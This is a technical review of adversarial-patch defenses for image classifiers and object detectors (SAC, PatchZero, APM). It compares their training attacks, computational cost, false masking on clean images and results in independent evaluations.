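Both networks trained with 3 steps rank above their 7-step counterparts in a 10-step test but far below them in a 100-step test. The better loss makes a large difference when training uses 3 steps but very little when it uses 7. It seems to make up for a short search, so SAC's 200-step training attack might gain less from it than the gradient argument alone suggests.

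A better test attack can also defeat a defense that survives more steps of a weaker one. Gu and colleagues reported that DDC-AT, an earlier adversarially trained segmentation network, kept 28.46% mIoU on PASCAL VOC under 10 steps of PGD and 10.51% under 100. With the same limit on pixel changes, Croce and colleagues reduced its mIoU to 1.3% with 300 steps of SegPGD and to zero with their own attacks. One of their attacks leaves misclassified pixels out of the loss. Another replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure whose gradient fades as a pixel becomes badly misclassified.

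Croce and colleagues also trained more robust networks, using a limit of 4/255 on the change to each pixel value. At that limit, different attacks on one of these networks left between 88.6% and 90.4% of pixels correct. At 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% correct, while the worst case over their own three attacks left 28.1%. Close agreement between attacks with different losses is useful evidence that none of them is stuck, but attacks that agree under the training conditions can disagree outside them.

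A network trained with 2 attack steps for 300 epochs and one trained with 5 steps for 50 epochs had almost the same pixel accuracy at the training limit of 4/255, 86.5% and 86.7%. At 8/255, the first had 44.1% and the second had 65.3%, a difference that would not have been visible from tests at the training limit alone.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the mIoU of an adversarially trained PSPNet fell from 74.78% to between 17.05% and 20.67%, depending on which of three 10-step attacks was used. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, by Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes an attack that starts from pixels selected by the network's confidence and spreads the perturbation to more confident ones. They report that this makes the attack more effective and the networks trained against it more robust.

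By contrast, Croce and colleagues got no benefit from using their new losses in adversarial training. They argue that a loss that gives little weight to badly misclassified pixels is good for attacking a network but bad for training it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because Gu and colleagues changed only the attack and kept cross-entropy for updating the network, which SAC could also do.

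All of this work concerns faint changes across the whole image, where the attacker tries to get as many pixels as possible misclassified, often more than 100,000. A patch attacker controls far fewer pixels, but can change them completely and may need to expose only a small part of the patch. The weakness of pixelwise cross-entropy applies directly to SAC's training attack, but not to those of PatchZero and APM, which use the downstream model's loss. It may make SAC's training less thorough than one would expect from 200 steps, but it doesn't inflate the test scores, because SAC's test attack also uses the detector's loss.

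A stronger test for all three systems could combine the two kinds of loss. The attacker would maximize the downstream model's loss plus a weighted term, computed before any threshold, for patch pixels that the segmenter still catches. This is close to the weighted sum that Metzen and colleagues used, and it would give the search a usable gradient even when the mask covers the whole patch. None of the three papers reports such a test, but it is worth trying because Carlini and Wagner succeeded after rewriting an attack loss.

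### Different goals and unfamiliar patches

APM's developers trained and tested it mainly against attacks that make objects disappear, so its flat curves do not show robustness to attacks that create false detections. SAC's tests are broader because their attacks maximize the detector's whole loss, which increases with both missed objects and false detections.

An attacker can also change the patch's size or position. In Chiang and colleagues' 50-step tests, narrowing APM's patches from 80% to 50% of each person's width lowered mAP from 88.6 to 84.7. With the patch at the bottom of the person's box, the same change lowered mAP from 81.7 to 62.3, far more than the separate effects of size and position would suggest. mAP there was still 83.7 at 60% width, so the drop is abrupt, and the single result at 50% could be an anomaly. If it is real, a smaller patch makes a much stronger attack at that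 position, and testing size and position separately would miss it.

For SAC, the most serious omission may be a second patch. Liu and colleagues place only one in each image, and their shape-completion rule depends on there being only one. If the segmenter marks $T$ pixels in the whole image and $I$ of them lie inside a square of side $s$, the Hamming distance between the mask and that square is $s^2+T-2I$. The rule requires this distance to be at most $\gamma s^2$, with $\gamma$ always below 1, so a square can pass only if it contains more than half of all marked pixels ($I>T/2$).

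If two equal patches are far apart and perfectly segmented, each contains exactly half of the marked pixels. No square passes, so the rule returns an empty mask and both patches stay in the image. If the segmenter marks slightly more of one patch, completion can cover at most that one. The version for unknown shapes avoids this failure because it also keeps the segmenter's own mask.

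## What the training costs in computation

Self-adversarial training uses each patch for only one update, whereas a segmenter can train on a stored patch many times. Most of the computation therefore goes into making patches.

### The cost of one update

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the patch. After $K$ steps, one more forward and backward pass updates the weights. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) therefore count $K+1$ such pairs of passes per update, compared with one in ordinary training. They train classifiers and detectors directly, without a segmenter.

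With a segmenter, the cost also depends on which networks each pass goes through. Let $c_S$ be the cost of a forward and backward pass through the segmenter, and $c_D$ the same for the downstream model. For each attacked image, the costs are

$$C_{\mathrm{SAC}}=(K+1)\,c_S,\qquad C_{\mathrm{PatchZero}}=K(c_S+c_D)+c_S,\qquad C_{\mathrm{APM}}=(K+1)(c_S+c_D).$$

SAC never runs the detector during self-adversarial training, and PatchZero's stage 2 uses the downstream model only for the attack. APM runs both the segmentation network and the downstream model throughout training.

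With $K=200$, SAC makes 201 passes through its U-Net for each attacked image. APM makes 11 passes on COCO and 31 on INRIA, but each pass includes YOLO. Lengthening APM's training attack on INRIA from 30 to 80 steps multiplies the computation per update by 81/31, or about 2.6.

These formulas overestimate the computation a little, because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. Metzen and colleagues trained a classifier on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in about 11 hours on one GPU. Adversarial training with five attack steps took about 47 hours, 4.3 times as long rather than the predicted six.

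### SAC in GPU-hours

Liu and colleagues report training times on a server with ten GeForce RTX 2080 Ti cards. The GPU-hours in this table are those times, in hours, multiplied by the number of cards used.

| Training run | Attack steps | Epochs | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter, stored patches | none during training | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Segmenter, self-adversarial | 200 | 1 | 80 | 40 |
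| Detector, adversarial | 30 | 10 | 3,200 | 1,200 |

Adversarially training the detector took 40 times as many GPU-hours as self-adversarial training on COCO, and 30 times as many on xView. The detector was trained for ten times as many epochs, and each epoch took four times as many GPU-hours on COCO and three times as many on xView, even though its training attack was much shorter. With a 200-step attack, one epoch of detector training on COCO would take about 2,100 GPU-hours.

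However, an epoch may not contain the same number of images in both runs. In the first stage, the U-Net processed 50,000 images five times in about three hours, or 43 milliseconds per image. At that speed, 201 passes over one image take 8.7 seconds, so 80 GPU-hours are enough for only about 33,000 of the 118,287 training images in COCO 2017. Attack steps may run faster, because the program doesn't load a new image for each one, but they would have to run 3.6 times as fast to cover the whole set.

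If the detector's epoch covered all 118,287 images, it took 9.7 GPU-seconds per image. That is close to the 8.7 estimated for the segmenter, so the fourfold difference per epoch could come mostly from the number of images. A pass through the U-Net would still take about a seventh of the computation of one through Faster R-CNN, but SAC's longer attack offsets that difference.

### The unreported cost of the stored patches

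Liu and colleagues do not report how long generating the 55,000 stored images took. Generating them may have required the most computation of any part of SAC's training, because every attack step went through Faster R-CNN.

The detector's training time gives a rough estimate. At 9.7 seconds for 31 passes, one pass takes about 0.314 GPU-seconds. If the stored patches also took 200 steps each, the total is

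$$55{,}000\times 200\times 0.314\ \text{s}\approx 960\ \text{GPU-hours},$$

or twelve times the cost of the self-adversarial stage. The real figure could be well below this, since an attack pass skips the weight gradients. But even a third of it would be four times the cost of self-adversarial training.

On this estimate, training SAC on COCO took about 1,040 GPU-hours in total, which is about a third of the computation needed to adversarially train the detector, rather than a fortieth. A defender can reuse the stored images to train other segmenters without generating them again. Fewer images or shorter attacks might also be enough, since the stored patches only have to give the segmenter a reasonable start.

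### Why APM looks expensive on one dataset and cheap on another

Chiang and colleagues timed APM and its competitors on a single Tesla V100, a data-center GPU. The table gives total training time and inference time per image. LGS, the fixed smoothing filter, needs no training.

| Defense | COCO, training | COCO, inference | INRIA, training | INRIA, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | – | 4,724 ms | – | 371 ms |
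| Adversarially trained detector | 5 h 40 min | 3,021 ms | 33 min | 29 ms |
| APM | 3 days | 204 ms | 15 min | 24 ms |

On COCO, training APM took almost 13 times as long as adversarially training the detector. Chiang and colleagues explain that the segmenter starts from scratch, while the detector is already trained, and that adversarial training of a pre-trained detector tends to stop early. On INRIA, APM took less than half as long as the detector. They interpret this as evidence that learning to mask patches is more efficient than retraining the detector itself.

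That interpretation is plausible but hard to check. With the same number of attack steps, an APM update takes more computation than a detector update because it includes an extra network. APM could therefore have finished sooner only by making fewer updates, but the reported times don't show how many updates each method made or why it stopped. Finishing early is also a doubtful benefit if training ends before the detector is robust.

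Whether training a segmenter takes more or less compute than adversarially training a detector depends heavily on the baseline. Liu and colleagues used 3,200 GPU-hours to adversarially train a detector on COCO, while Chiang and colleagues used less than six. Their detectors, GPUs, attack lengths and decisions about when to stop all differed. APM took 72 GPU-hours, close to the 80 for SAC's self-adversarial stage. Yet SAC appears to need one-fortieth of the compute of detector training and APM 13 times as much, so neither ratio applies to segmenter training in general.

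### The cost after training

A deployed segmenter adds a forward pass for every image, whether or not it contains a patch. Xu and colleagues report no training time for PatchZero, but they timed inference on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using one RTX 2080 Ti. The undefended classifier took 8 minutes and PatchZero took 12, so the segmenter added about 5 milliseconds per image. PatchCleanser, which classifies many masked copies of each image, took 758 minutes. PatchZero used 3.33 GB of GPU memory, compared with 1.96 GB for the classifier alone and 7.32 GB for PatchCleanser.

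APM takes 24 milliseconds per frame on INRIA, or about 41 frames per second, which is fast enough for live video. Its much larger speed advantage over the adversarially trained detector on COCO is harder to interpret. Chiang and colleagues found that non-maximum suppression, which discards overlapping boxes, took 2,338 of that detector's 3,021 milliseconds because the detector proposed far more boxes. The remaining 683 milliseconds are still more than three times as long as APM takes, even though APM runs both a YOLO detector and a segmenter, so something else must have slowed the detector down. Without a time for the undefended YOLO, one can't tell how much time the segmenter adds.

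SAC also has to run shape completion, which could be slow because it compares the mask with every possible square. Liu and colleagues first build a table of running totals so that they don't have to count the pixels in each square separately. Each entry holds the number of marked pixels above and to the left of a point, so four entries give the number inside any square. The work for one patch size then grows in proportion to the number of pixels in the image. On COCO, SAC considers five sizes and up to 15 values of the tolerance $\gamma$. A clean image with an empty mask is the slowest case, because no square passes and the search goes through all 15 values.

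### Fewer steps, or a better starting point

The simplest way to reduce the computation needed for training is to lower $K$. A warm start also helps, because the patches it uses in the early updates take less computation to generate. Judging by PatchZero's inference times, a step through both networks takes about 1.5 times as much computation as a step through the classifier alone, so a downstream-only attack saves about a third of the computation per step. Storing and reusing its patches saves much more. Xu and colleagues' claim that their warm start greatly speeds up training is therefore reasonable.

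With a smaller $K$, the model may learn to resist only short attacks. The classifier that Metzen and colleagues trained with five-step attacks reached 57% accuracy on clean images but only 6% under the worst of their 2,500-step attacks, hardly better than the 2% of an undefended classifier. The test attacks were more constrained than the training attacks but ran for many more steps. They used universal patches, which each had to work on many images, while the training attacks could use a different patch for every image.

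Their remedy, meta adversarial training, keeps a bank of 1,000 patches throughout training. For each image, the program takes a patch $\Xi$ from the bank, improves it with five attack steps to get a new patch $\xi$, and trains the classifier on $\xi$. It then moves the stored patch part of the way towards the new one:

$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi,\qquad \sigma=0.25.$$

Each attack that uses a patch from the bank starts from the version improved by the previous attack. The search therefore continues throughout training, although each update runs only a few steps of it. Each patch keeps its own target class and step size so that the bank doesn't fill up with copies of the same attack.

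Self-adversarial training raised the worst-case accuracy from 6% to 53%. Metzen and colleagues report one hour of extra training time in a run of about two days, which seems low for the full method. Before each attack, the full method tries five patches from the bank and keeps the most harmful, which takes at least five extra forward passes. The one-hour figure may be for a simpler version that picks a patch at random and reaches 48%.

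Reusing stored patches is not enough if too few are stored. An earlier method that updates a single patch one step at a time kept 41% accuracy against attacks that started from random noise, but only 9% against attacks that started from pieces of real images, because its training had prepared the classifier for only one kind of search. A training method for segmenters that uses little computation would need to be tested against both kinds of attack, especially since natural-looking starting points are a likely weakness of SAC and PatchZero.

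### Patches from a generator

A generator network can remove the inner search by producing a patch in one forward pass. In *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse train such a generator to fool an object detector while the detector learns to resist its patches. Training alternates between the two networks, so the generator's patches keep changing with the detector's weights. This greatly reduces the computation per update, but the generator also needs training. The schedule lists 270,000 "epochs", presumably meaning iterations, for the generator alone and as many for the two networks together, but doesn't give the training time in hours.

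The protection did not extend to adaptive attacks. With one version of Faster R-CNN, the training raised mAP from 3.86% to 33.06% against patches optimized for the original detector, but mAP was only 5.63% against patches optimized for the newly trained one. Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator produced too few different attacks, perhaps because training was too short. SAC's segmenter was similarly weak after training only on stored patches, so changing the patches during training is not enough if they cover too few of the attacker's options.

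### Using one backward pass twice

A more recent approach adds almost no computation for the attack step. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train object detectors with FreeAT, which computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in the same backward pass and updates both at once. Repeating this eight times on the same images gives eight attack steps and eight weight updates, while ordinary adversarial training with eight attack steps would need nine passes for one weight update. Li and colleagues describe the total computation as comparable to that of standard training, though they also start from a backbone network that had already undergone adversarial training.

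Li and colleagues also save computation when choosing the patch's position. Earlier methods test several positions with separate forward passes, which takes a lot of computation when an image contains many objects. Li and colleagues instead place a patch at random within each object's box, divide it into 64 squares and keep the half with the largest average gradients, which the backward pass has already computed. Choosing the squares at random lowered average precision on INRIA from 77.6% to 59.0% under a patch attack designed to hide people.

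Reducing the computation makes the training attack much weaker. Each patch starts with no change to the image and takes eight steps of 8/255, so a pixel can move by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range. Training on such patches alone gave no protection in the same test, scoring 35.4% against 37.3% for the undefended detector. Adding faint noise over the whole image raised the score to 72.8%. Li and colleagues do not compare FreeAT with a full PGD attack at the same settings.

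Of the three patch segmenters, SAC is best suited to computing the attack and training gradients in a single backward pass, because its attack maximizes the same cross-entropy that its training minimizes. PatchZero would still need two backward passes, because its attack and its segmenter use different losses. APM could use a single pass if its attack maximized the detector's loss instead of lowering the sum of detection scores.

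With eight repetitions, SAC would make eight passes per image instead of 201. But at its present step size of 0.01, each pixel's value could change by only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. SAC would need larger steps, or a bank of patches that it continues to optimize from one image to the next.

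## False masking and the loss on clean images

A deployed segmenter processes every image, and most images contain no patch, so anything it removes from them is lost with no benefit. Self-adversarial training could increase this loss because it teaches the segmenter to mark a wider range of patterns, some of which also occur in ordinary scenes.

### Why harder training patches can cause false alarms

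Liu and colleagues write that their self-adversarial stage makes the segmenter better at detecting any "patch-like" area. A traffic sign, a film poster or a patterned carpet could fit that description, since each has strong colors and sharp edges in a confined area. Few of these objects look like the noisy patches in a stored training set. But the training attack searches for patterns that the segmenter misses, so the examples labelled as patches may come to include some that resemble real objects.

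The cross-entropy loss shows roughly when this becomes a problem. Suppose the segmenter could choose its output $p$ separately for each visual pattern. Let $a$ be the total weight in the loss of the pixels that show this pattern inside patches, and $c$ the total weight of those that show it in ordinary scenery. The pattern then contributes $-a\log p-c\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at

$$p=\frac{a}{a+c}.$$

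With a threshold of 0.5, the segmenter marks the pattern when $a>c$.

SAC weights the loss on clean images by $\lambda=0.3$ and the loss on attacked images by 0.7. For a 100 by 100 patch in a 500 by 500 image, patch pixels have a total weight of $0.7\times10{,}000=7{,}000$, and clean pixels have $0.3\times250{,}000+0.7\times240{,}000=243{,}000$. A pattern's share of patch pixels must therefore be about 35 times its share of clean pixels before the segmenter marks it. Sky, grass and brick are unlikely to reach that ratio. A poster texture that makes up one clean pixel in 100,000 reaches it once it makes up one patch pixel in about 2,900. This is a rough guide, because a real network doesn't treat each pattern separately, but it suggests that false alarms will mostly affect uncommon objects.

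Clean training images counteract this less than one might expect, because attacked images also consist mostly of clean pixels. Without clean images, the required ratio would fall from 35 to 24. Clean images also teach the segmenter that an image may contain no patch. If every training image contained a patch, the segmenter could learn to mark the most suspicious region in any scene. PatchZero guards against this by training on equal numbers of attacked and clean images, whereas APM's published algorithm uses only attacked images.

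### Clean scores with and without the defense

The table compares scores on images without patches. ImageNet, RESISC-45 and UCF101 scores are accuracy in percent, and the rest are average precision. The PASCAL VOC score is averaged over several overlap requirements, which is stricter than the score at an overlap of 0.5.

| System and test | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, COCO, Faster R-CNN | 49.0 | 49.0 |
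| SAC, COCO, SSD | 44.5 | 44.4 |
| SAC, xView | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| PatchZero, ImageNet | 81.62 | 81.48 |
| PatchZero, RESISC-45 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| PatchZero, PASCAL VOC | 49.2 | 48.4 |
| PatchZero, UCF101 | 94.55 | 94.55 |
| APM, COCO, fixed detector weights | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| APM, INRIA, fixed detector weights | 87.4 | 83.0 |
| APM, INRIA, free weights, 30 training steps | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| APM, INRIA, free weights, 50 training steps | 87.4 | 83.3 |
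| APM, INRIA, free weights, 80 training steps | 87.4 | 83.0 |
| APM, INRIA, RetinaNet, free weights | 71.1 | 66.4 |

SAC and PatchZero lose very little performance on clean images. By comparison, the fixed filters that Liu and colleagues tested on COCO lowered clean mAP to between 42.7 and 46.0, because they alter images even when there is no patch. PatchZero's loss on ImageNet is a net 70 images out of 50,000. Its largest loss is on PASCAL VOC, where the score at an overlap of 0.5 also falls, from 76.4 to 75.3.

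These scores are for the finished systems. Liu and colleagues don't report scores on clean images for the versions in their ablation, so we can't tell whether the self-adversarial stage increased false masking. If it did, the increase was too small to affect the final mAP.

APM's results on INRIA are worse but harder to interpret. The 4.4-point loss with fixed detector weights must come from the masks, and it is the clearest evidence of harmful false masking in the three papers.

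When its weights were not frozen, the detector itself may have become worse on clean images. When Chiang and colleagues lengthened the training attack, their adversarially trained detector without a segmenter lost at least as much clean mAP as APM did, even though it uses no masks. False masking probably explains little of the RetinaNet result either, because the segmenter often masked nothing there.

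Running the jointly trained detector on clean images with the segmenter switched off could separate the two causes. If the score recovered, the masks were responsible, and if it stayed low, the detector was. Either way, the INRIA results weaken the claim that APM avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and clean performance.

### A third of a pixel per image

Xu and colleagues also report a direct measure of false masking. On clean RESISC-45 images, their segmenter has a false-positive rate of $5.05\times10^{-6}$. This must be a rate per pixel, because even one false alarm among all 31,500 images in the dataset would give a rate per image six times as high. For a 256 by 256 image, the expected number of wrongly marked pixels is

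$$65{,}536\times5.05\times10^{-6}\approx0.33.$$

The average is tiny, but it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. There could be one stray pixel in every third image, which would probably be harmless, or a false mask as large as a whole patch, about 5,900 pixels, in one image out of 18,000. If the rate was measured before dilation, the final masked area may also be larger, because dilating by three pixels in every direction would turn a single stray pixel into a 7 by 7 square.

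RESISC-45 is also a favorable dataset for this measurement, since PatchZero loses no clean accuracy there. Xu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for PASCAL VOC, where PatchZero does lose clean accuracy. The rate could be much higher on VOC, because its everyday photographs contain more signs, screens and printed clothing than RESISC-45's aerial images do.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) independently tested SAC for comparison with its own defense, which adds patches to an image and checks how the object detector reacts. SAC was retrained for the test on patches from two attack methods, but the paper doesn't state whether this included the self-adversarial stage. The retrained version raised a false alarm on 0.4% of 6,071 clean images, or about 24. At that rate, a camera recording 30 frames per second would produce about seven false alarms a minute, probably in bursts because successive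 frames look alike.

SAC's low false-positive rate came with poor detection. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.445. With so few false alarms, that score means SAC missed about 70% of the attacked images. A segmenter can avoid false alarms by marking very little, so a false-positive rate is informative only alongside a detection rate.

### How shape completion enlarges a small error

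SAC's shape completion can turn a few wrongly marked pixels into a large mask, because its search for a square that passes ends with very loose tolerances. The values are

$$\gamma_t=1-0.9\times0.7^{\,t-1},\qquad t=1,\dots,15,$$

so the tolerance starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.9939.

Suppose the segmenter marks a single block of $n$ pixels in a clean image and nothing else. A square of side $s$ that contains the whole block differs from the segmenter's mask in $s^2-n$ pixels, so it passes when

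$$\frac{n}{s^2}\ge0.9\times0.7^{\,t-1}.$$

The mismatch between a 2 by 2 block and the smallest square on SAC's list, 25 by 25, is $621/625=0.9936$. This exceeds the tolerance in round 14, 0.9913, but is just within the tolerance in the last round. Only the smallest square passes, because a 50 by 50 square would need at least 16 marked pixels and the block has 4.

Every 25 by 25 square that contains all four pixels passes, and the algorithm masks all of them. Such a square can take 24 positions horizontally and 24 vertically, so together the squares cover an area 48 pixels wide and 48 high. Four wrong pixels have become 2,304. The same calculation for larger blocks, away from the image border, gives these masks:

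| Wrongly marked block | First round that passes | Completed mask | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 15 | 48×48 | 576 times |
| 5×5 | 10 | 45×45 | 81 times |
| 10×10 | 6 | 40×40 | 16 times |
| 20×20 | 2 | 30×30 | 2.25 times |

Completion can also remove false alarms. A block of fewer than four pixels never passes, so it disappears from the completed mask. Two equal blocks that are too far apart to fit in one square also disappear, for the same reason that SAC can miss two equal patches.

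Liu and colleagues chose the tolerances by testing 48 settings on 200 xView images, and their results suggest that enlarged false alarms occur but barely lower clean mAP. Clean mAP was 23.1% in all 35 settings whose final tolerance was below 0.975. It was 23.0% in 11 of the 13 settings with a higher final tolerance, where a lone block of about 16 pixels or fewer can trigger a mask. One or two of the clean images may have contained a small false alarm that only the loosest tolerances enlarged, which would explain this pattern. With the settings they chose, going from 10 rounds to 15 also lowered clean mAP by 0.1 points, but it raised mAP under attack with 50 by 50 patches from 17.3% to 19.2%.

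False masking may do more harm in scenes with small or crowded objects. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), which presents a defense for cameras that can move to a better viewpoint, found that SAC's completion covered too much of the image in simulated driving scenes and made later detection harder. This observation comes from example images with patches, not from a count over clean images.

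### What an unchanged score can hide

SAC's unchanged mAP on COCO shows that false masks rarely remove every object from an image. If they did so in 2 of the 1,000 test images, mAP would fall by about 0.1 points, roughly the smallest change the rounded scores can show. But the segmenter could mask some sky or pavement in many images without affecting mAP. It could also cover part of an object and still leave enough for the detector to draw an acceptable box.

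Averaging over COCO's 80 classes can also hide damage to a single class. If false masking lowered average precision for stop signs from 60 to 56, the mean over all classes would fall by only 0.05 points. For a self-driving car, that drop for stop signs could be the most important error in the test. Signs also seem to be among the objects that a segmenter is most likely to mistake for patches.

Better measures would be easy to compute from the masks. One is the share of clean images in which the segmenter masks anything, along with the average masked area in those images. Another is the share of each object's area that the mask covers, reported by class. Comparing these values before and after self-adversarial training, and before and after shape completion, would show what each step contributes. A smaller test set of signs, posters, screens and patterned clothing would probably be more informative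 than another thousand ordinary photographs.

### When the mask covers an object

False masking can also occur next to a real patch. Chiang and colleagues show failures in which APM's mask covers too many clean pixels and the detector misses people near the edge of the picture. In other examples, the mask leads the detector to report a person who isn't there. They don't count these failures, but APM's scores under attack include whatever damage the false masking causes.

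When a real patch covers an object, it causes a loss that no segmenter can prevent and that is separate from false masking. Even with a perfect mask, this loss is 5.1 points of accuracy with the 9% patches on RESISC-45, but only 0.2 with the 2% patches on ImageNet. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a certified defense against patches that hide objects, excludes patches that cover an entire object, since even a person couldn't detect a completely hidden object.

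Some of this loss is avoidable when the patch is faint, though. Liu and colleagues point out that the pixels under such a patch may still contain useful information, which one could try to reconstruct instead of blacking out the area. They also suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks. That should make false masks less harmful as well, but it requires retraining the detector.

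### Provoking the mask on purpose

An attacker could exploit false masking by making the segmenter hide a real object. The attacker would only need a print that the segmenter reliably marks, not a patch that fools the detector. Self-adversarial training should make such prints easier to find.

SAC's completion could make this attack very effective. Suppose two marks on a wall each appear in the image as a block 6 pixels wide and 8 high, side by side and 98 pixels apart. If the segmenter marks exactly these 96 pixels, none of the squares SAC tests that are smaller than 125 by 125 can contain both blocks, and a square that contains only one fails the tolerance test. In the last round, a 125 by 125 square that contains both has a mismatch of $(15{,}625-96)/15{,}625=0.99386$, just under the tolerance of 0.99390. The union of all such squares is 140 pixels wide and 242 high, which could hide a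 person standing between the marks. Nobody has reported trying this. It would fail if the segmenter missed even one of the 96 pixels, though slightly larger marks would leave some margin.

None of the three papers measures provoked masking separately. Their adaptive attacks could find it, because they maximize the harm to the whole pipeline. But the SAC and PatchZero tests place the patch at random, while an attacker who wants to hide a particular object would choose the position. The attack on SAC also has no gradient for the search over tolerances, so it may not find the patterns that produce the largest masks.

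The nearest available evidence comes from PatchZero's RESISC-45 tests, where 0.9% of the marked pixels lay outside the patch. That is about 53 pixels per attacked image, compared with 0.33 per clean image, so a real patch does increase false masking, probably along its border. But the adaptive attack caused no more false masking than the downstream-only attack. Wrongly masking a little more of an aerial scene may not change its class, so this attacker had less reason to cause false masking than someone who wants to hide a pedestrian.

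Attackers have a stronger incentive to exploit false masking in face recognition, because it can help those who want to avoid being recognized. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), which proposed an earlier defense based on moving the camera, compared SAC trained on random-noise patches with SAC trained on better data. The version trained on better data segmented patches more accurately but was more likely to mask eyes and noses, which made people harder to identify.

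Liu and colleagues mention that SAC's mask could also serve as an attack alert, so an operator could notice a mask provoked by an attacker even when it hides the object. But if clean images often triggered false alarms, operators would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

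## How the trained segmenters fared in other authors' tests

Nearly all the scores so far come from the people who built the system being tested. Other groups have tested SAC several times, usually with worse results, but have tested PatchZero only in versions they retrained themselves. None of the comparisons below includes APM.

A low score in such a test can have three causes. The patches may be unlike any in the segmenter's training data, the attacker may have optimized them to evade the segmenter, or the group running the test may have set the system up badly. Self-adversarial training is meant to counter patches optimized for evasion, so only attacks of that kind test it directly, but most published comparisons use patches made without regard to the segmenter.

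### Unfamiliar patches

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, which presents the rival defense NutNet, makes the broadest criticism. NutNet's developers argue that SAC, PatchZero and APM are too closely tied to the patches and tasks they were trained on, that attackers can fool the segmenter as well as the detector, and that segmentation networks are too slow for real-time use. Of the three defenses, they tested only SAC, and they don't state where its weights came from or whether its training included the self-adversarial stage.

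The main comparison tested six detectors on INRIA photographs with patches from earlier attacks placed on the people. Those attacks had optimized the patches to hide people from a detector, without regard to SAC. Over the 32 reported scores, average precision for people comes to 54.8% with no defense, slightly less with SAC (52.7%) and 78.4% with NutNet.

SAC did far better when Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defenses under common conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They were promoting a new dataset but no defense of their own. They also put patches on people and, in their main comparison, attacked only the detector. Averaged over eleven detectors, SAC raised average precision from 30.7% to 60.9%, and NutNet raised it to 76.5%. They used the weights released by SAC's developers, so the segmenter had presumably gone through self-adversarial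 training.

The two results differ partly because many of the patches in NutNet's comparison did little damage. SAC raised the score in 9 of the 11 cases where the undefended detector scored below 45%, but lowered it in 16 of the other 21. When a patch is weak, a mask that also covers parts of the person outside the patch can reduce detection more than the patch does.

SAC also seems to have missed many patches completely. On one set of transformed patches, its masks covered 53% of the patch area, compared with 97% for NutNet. When NutNet's developers masked a random half of the pixels in one kind of patch, YOLOv2's score rose from 21.8% to 72.2%, but SAC raised it only to 34.0%. SAC therefore probably detected some patches and missed others, rather than covering about half of each. The published examples show it missing small ones.

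Patch size may explain part of this. SAC's stored training patches were all 100 by 100 pixels. NutNet's developers set each patch's height to a fifth or a quarter of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. For a person 80 pixels wide and 180 high, a fifth of the diagonal is about 39 pixels. Zheng and colleagues found that defenses located large patches more accurately than small ones. Self-adversarial training changes the pixels inside the patch but not its size, so it can't prepare the segmenter for sizes missing from training.

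SAC also did poorly on natural-looking patches. For two kinds that resemble pictures of dogs, the overlap between SAC's masks and the true patches was 0.07% and 1.32% of their combined area, and SAC changed average precision by at most 0.2 points. These patches are also weaker, since the undefended detectors still scored between 71% and 74%.

SAC did little against patches that make a detector report an object that isn't there. NutNet's developers tested 11 combinations of such patches and detectors. In five, the score with SAC equalled the undefended score to three decimal places, so the segmenter had probably marked nothing that affected the result. In the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, SAC roughly halved the score for false people on YOLOv2, from 35.4% to 18.2% (lower is better here). On the other five detectors, it lowered the score by at most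 4.4 points and sometimes raised it.

### What retraining on more patches changed

Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on part of their own dataset, which contains 94 types of patch. On five attacks represented in the new training data, its average score rose from 61.0% to 73.9%. They also tested it on two attacks they had left out of the training data. One imitates a printed garment called an adversarial cloak, and the other a printed T-shirt. SAC's score rose from 4.2% to 71.3% on the cloak patches and from 34.3% to 64.5% on the T-shirt ones.

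The large gains from retraining SAC on other patches are the best evidence that unfamiliar patches caused many of its low scores. The variety of the patches seems to matter too. Retraining on an older dataset with 25 types of patch gave 63.2% on the cloak and 45.1% on the T-shirt.

It also shows a limit of self-adversarial training. The attack always searches in the same way and may never produce the smooth, printable or natural-looking patches that other methods tend to generate. A varied store of patches can supply these when added to the training data.

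Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the retraining included a self-adversarial stage, and they report no adaptive attack on the retrained segmenter. The retrained segmenter could be better at recognizing known kinds of patch but still as easy to evade, or easier.

### The same attack on a different detector

*AntiStyler* (2026) tested SAC's released code and weights on COCO. The paper presents its own defense, which masks pixels whose texture resembles random noise. The researchers put one patch on the object that the detector had found with the most confidence. The patch's side or diameter was 30% to 50% of the shorter side of the object's box. They used three standard attacks at the default settings of a public software library, and all three targeted only the detector.

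The table gives mAP in percent for the undefended detector and for SAC. DETR is a transformer-based detector, newer than Faster R-CNN. The clean scores differ between attacks because each attack has its own set of about 300 images.

| Detector and attack | Clean, undefended | Clean, SAC | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, original adversarial patch | 51.6 | 51.6 | 16.6 | 22.7 |
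| Faster R-CNN, PGD | 45.8 | 45.8 | 22.3 | 35.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, DPatch | 49.4 | 49.4 | 23.0 | 31.5 |
| DETR, original adversarial patch | 52.8 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 34.6 |
| DETR, PGD | 53.6 | 53.5 | 29.0 | 32.9 |
| DETR, DPatch | 56.8 | 56.7 | 35.5 | 43.1 |

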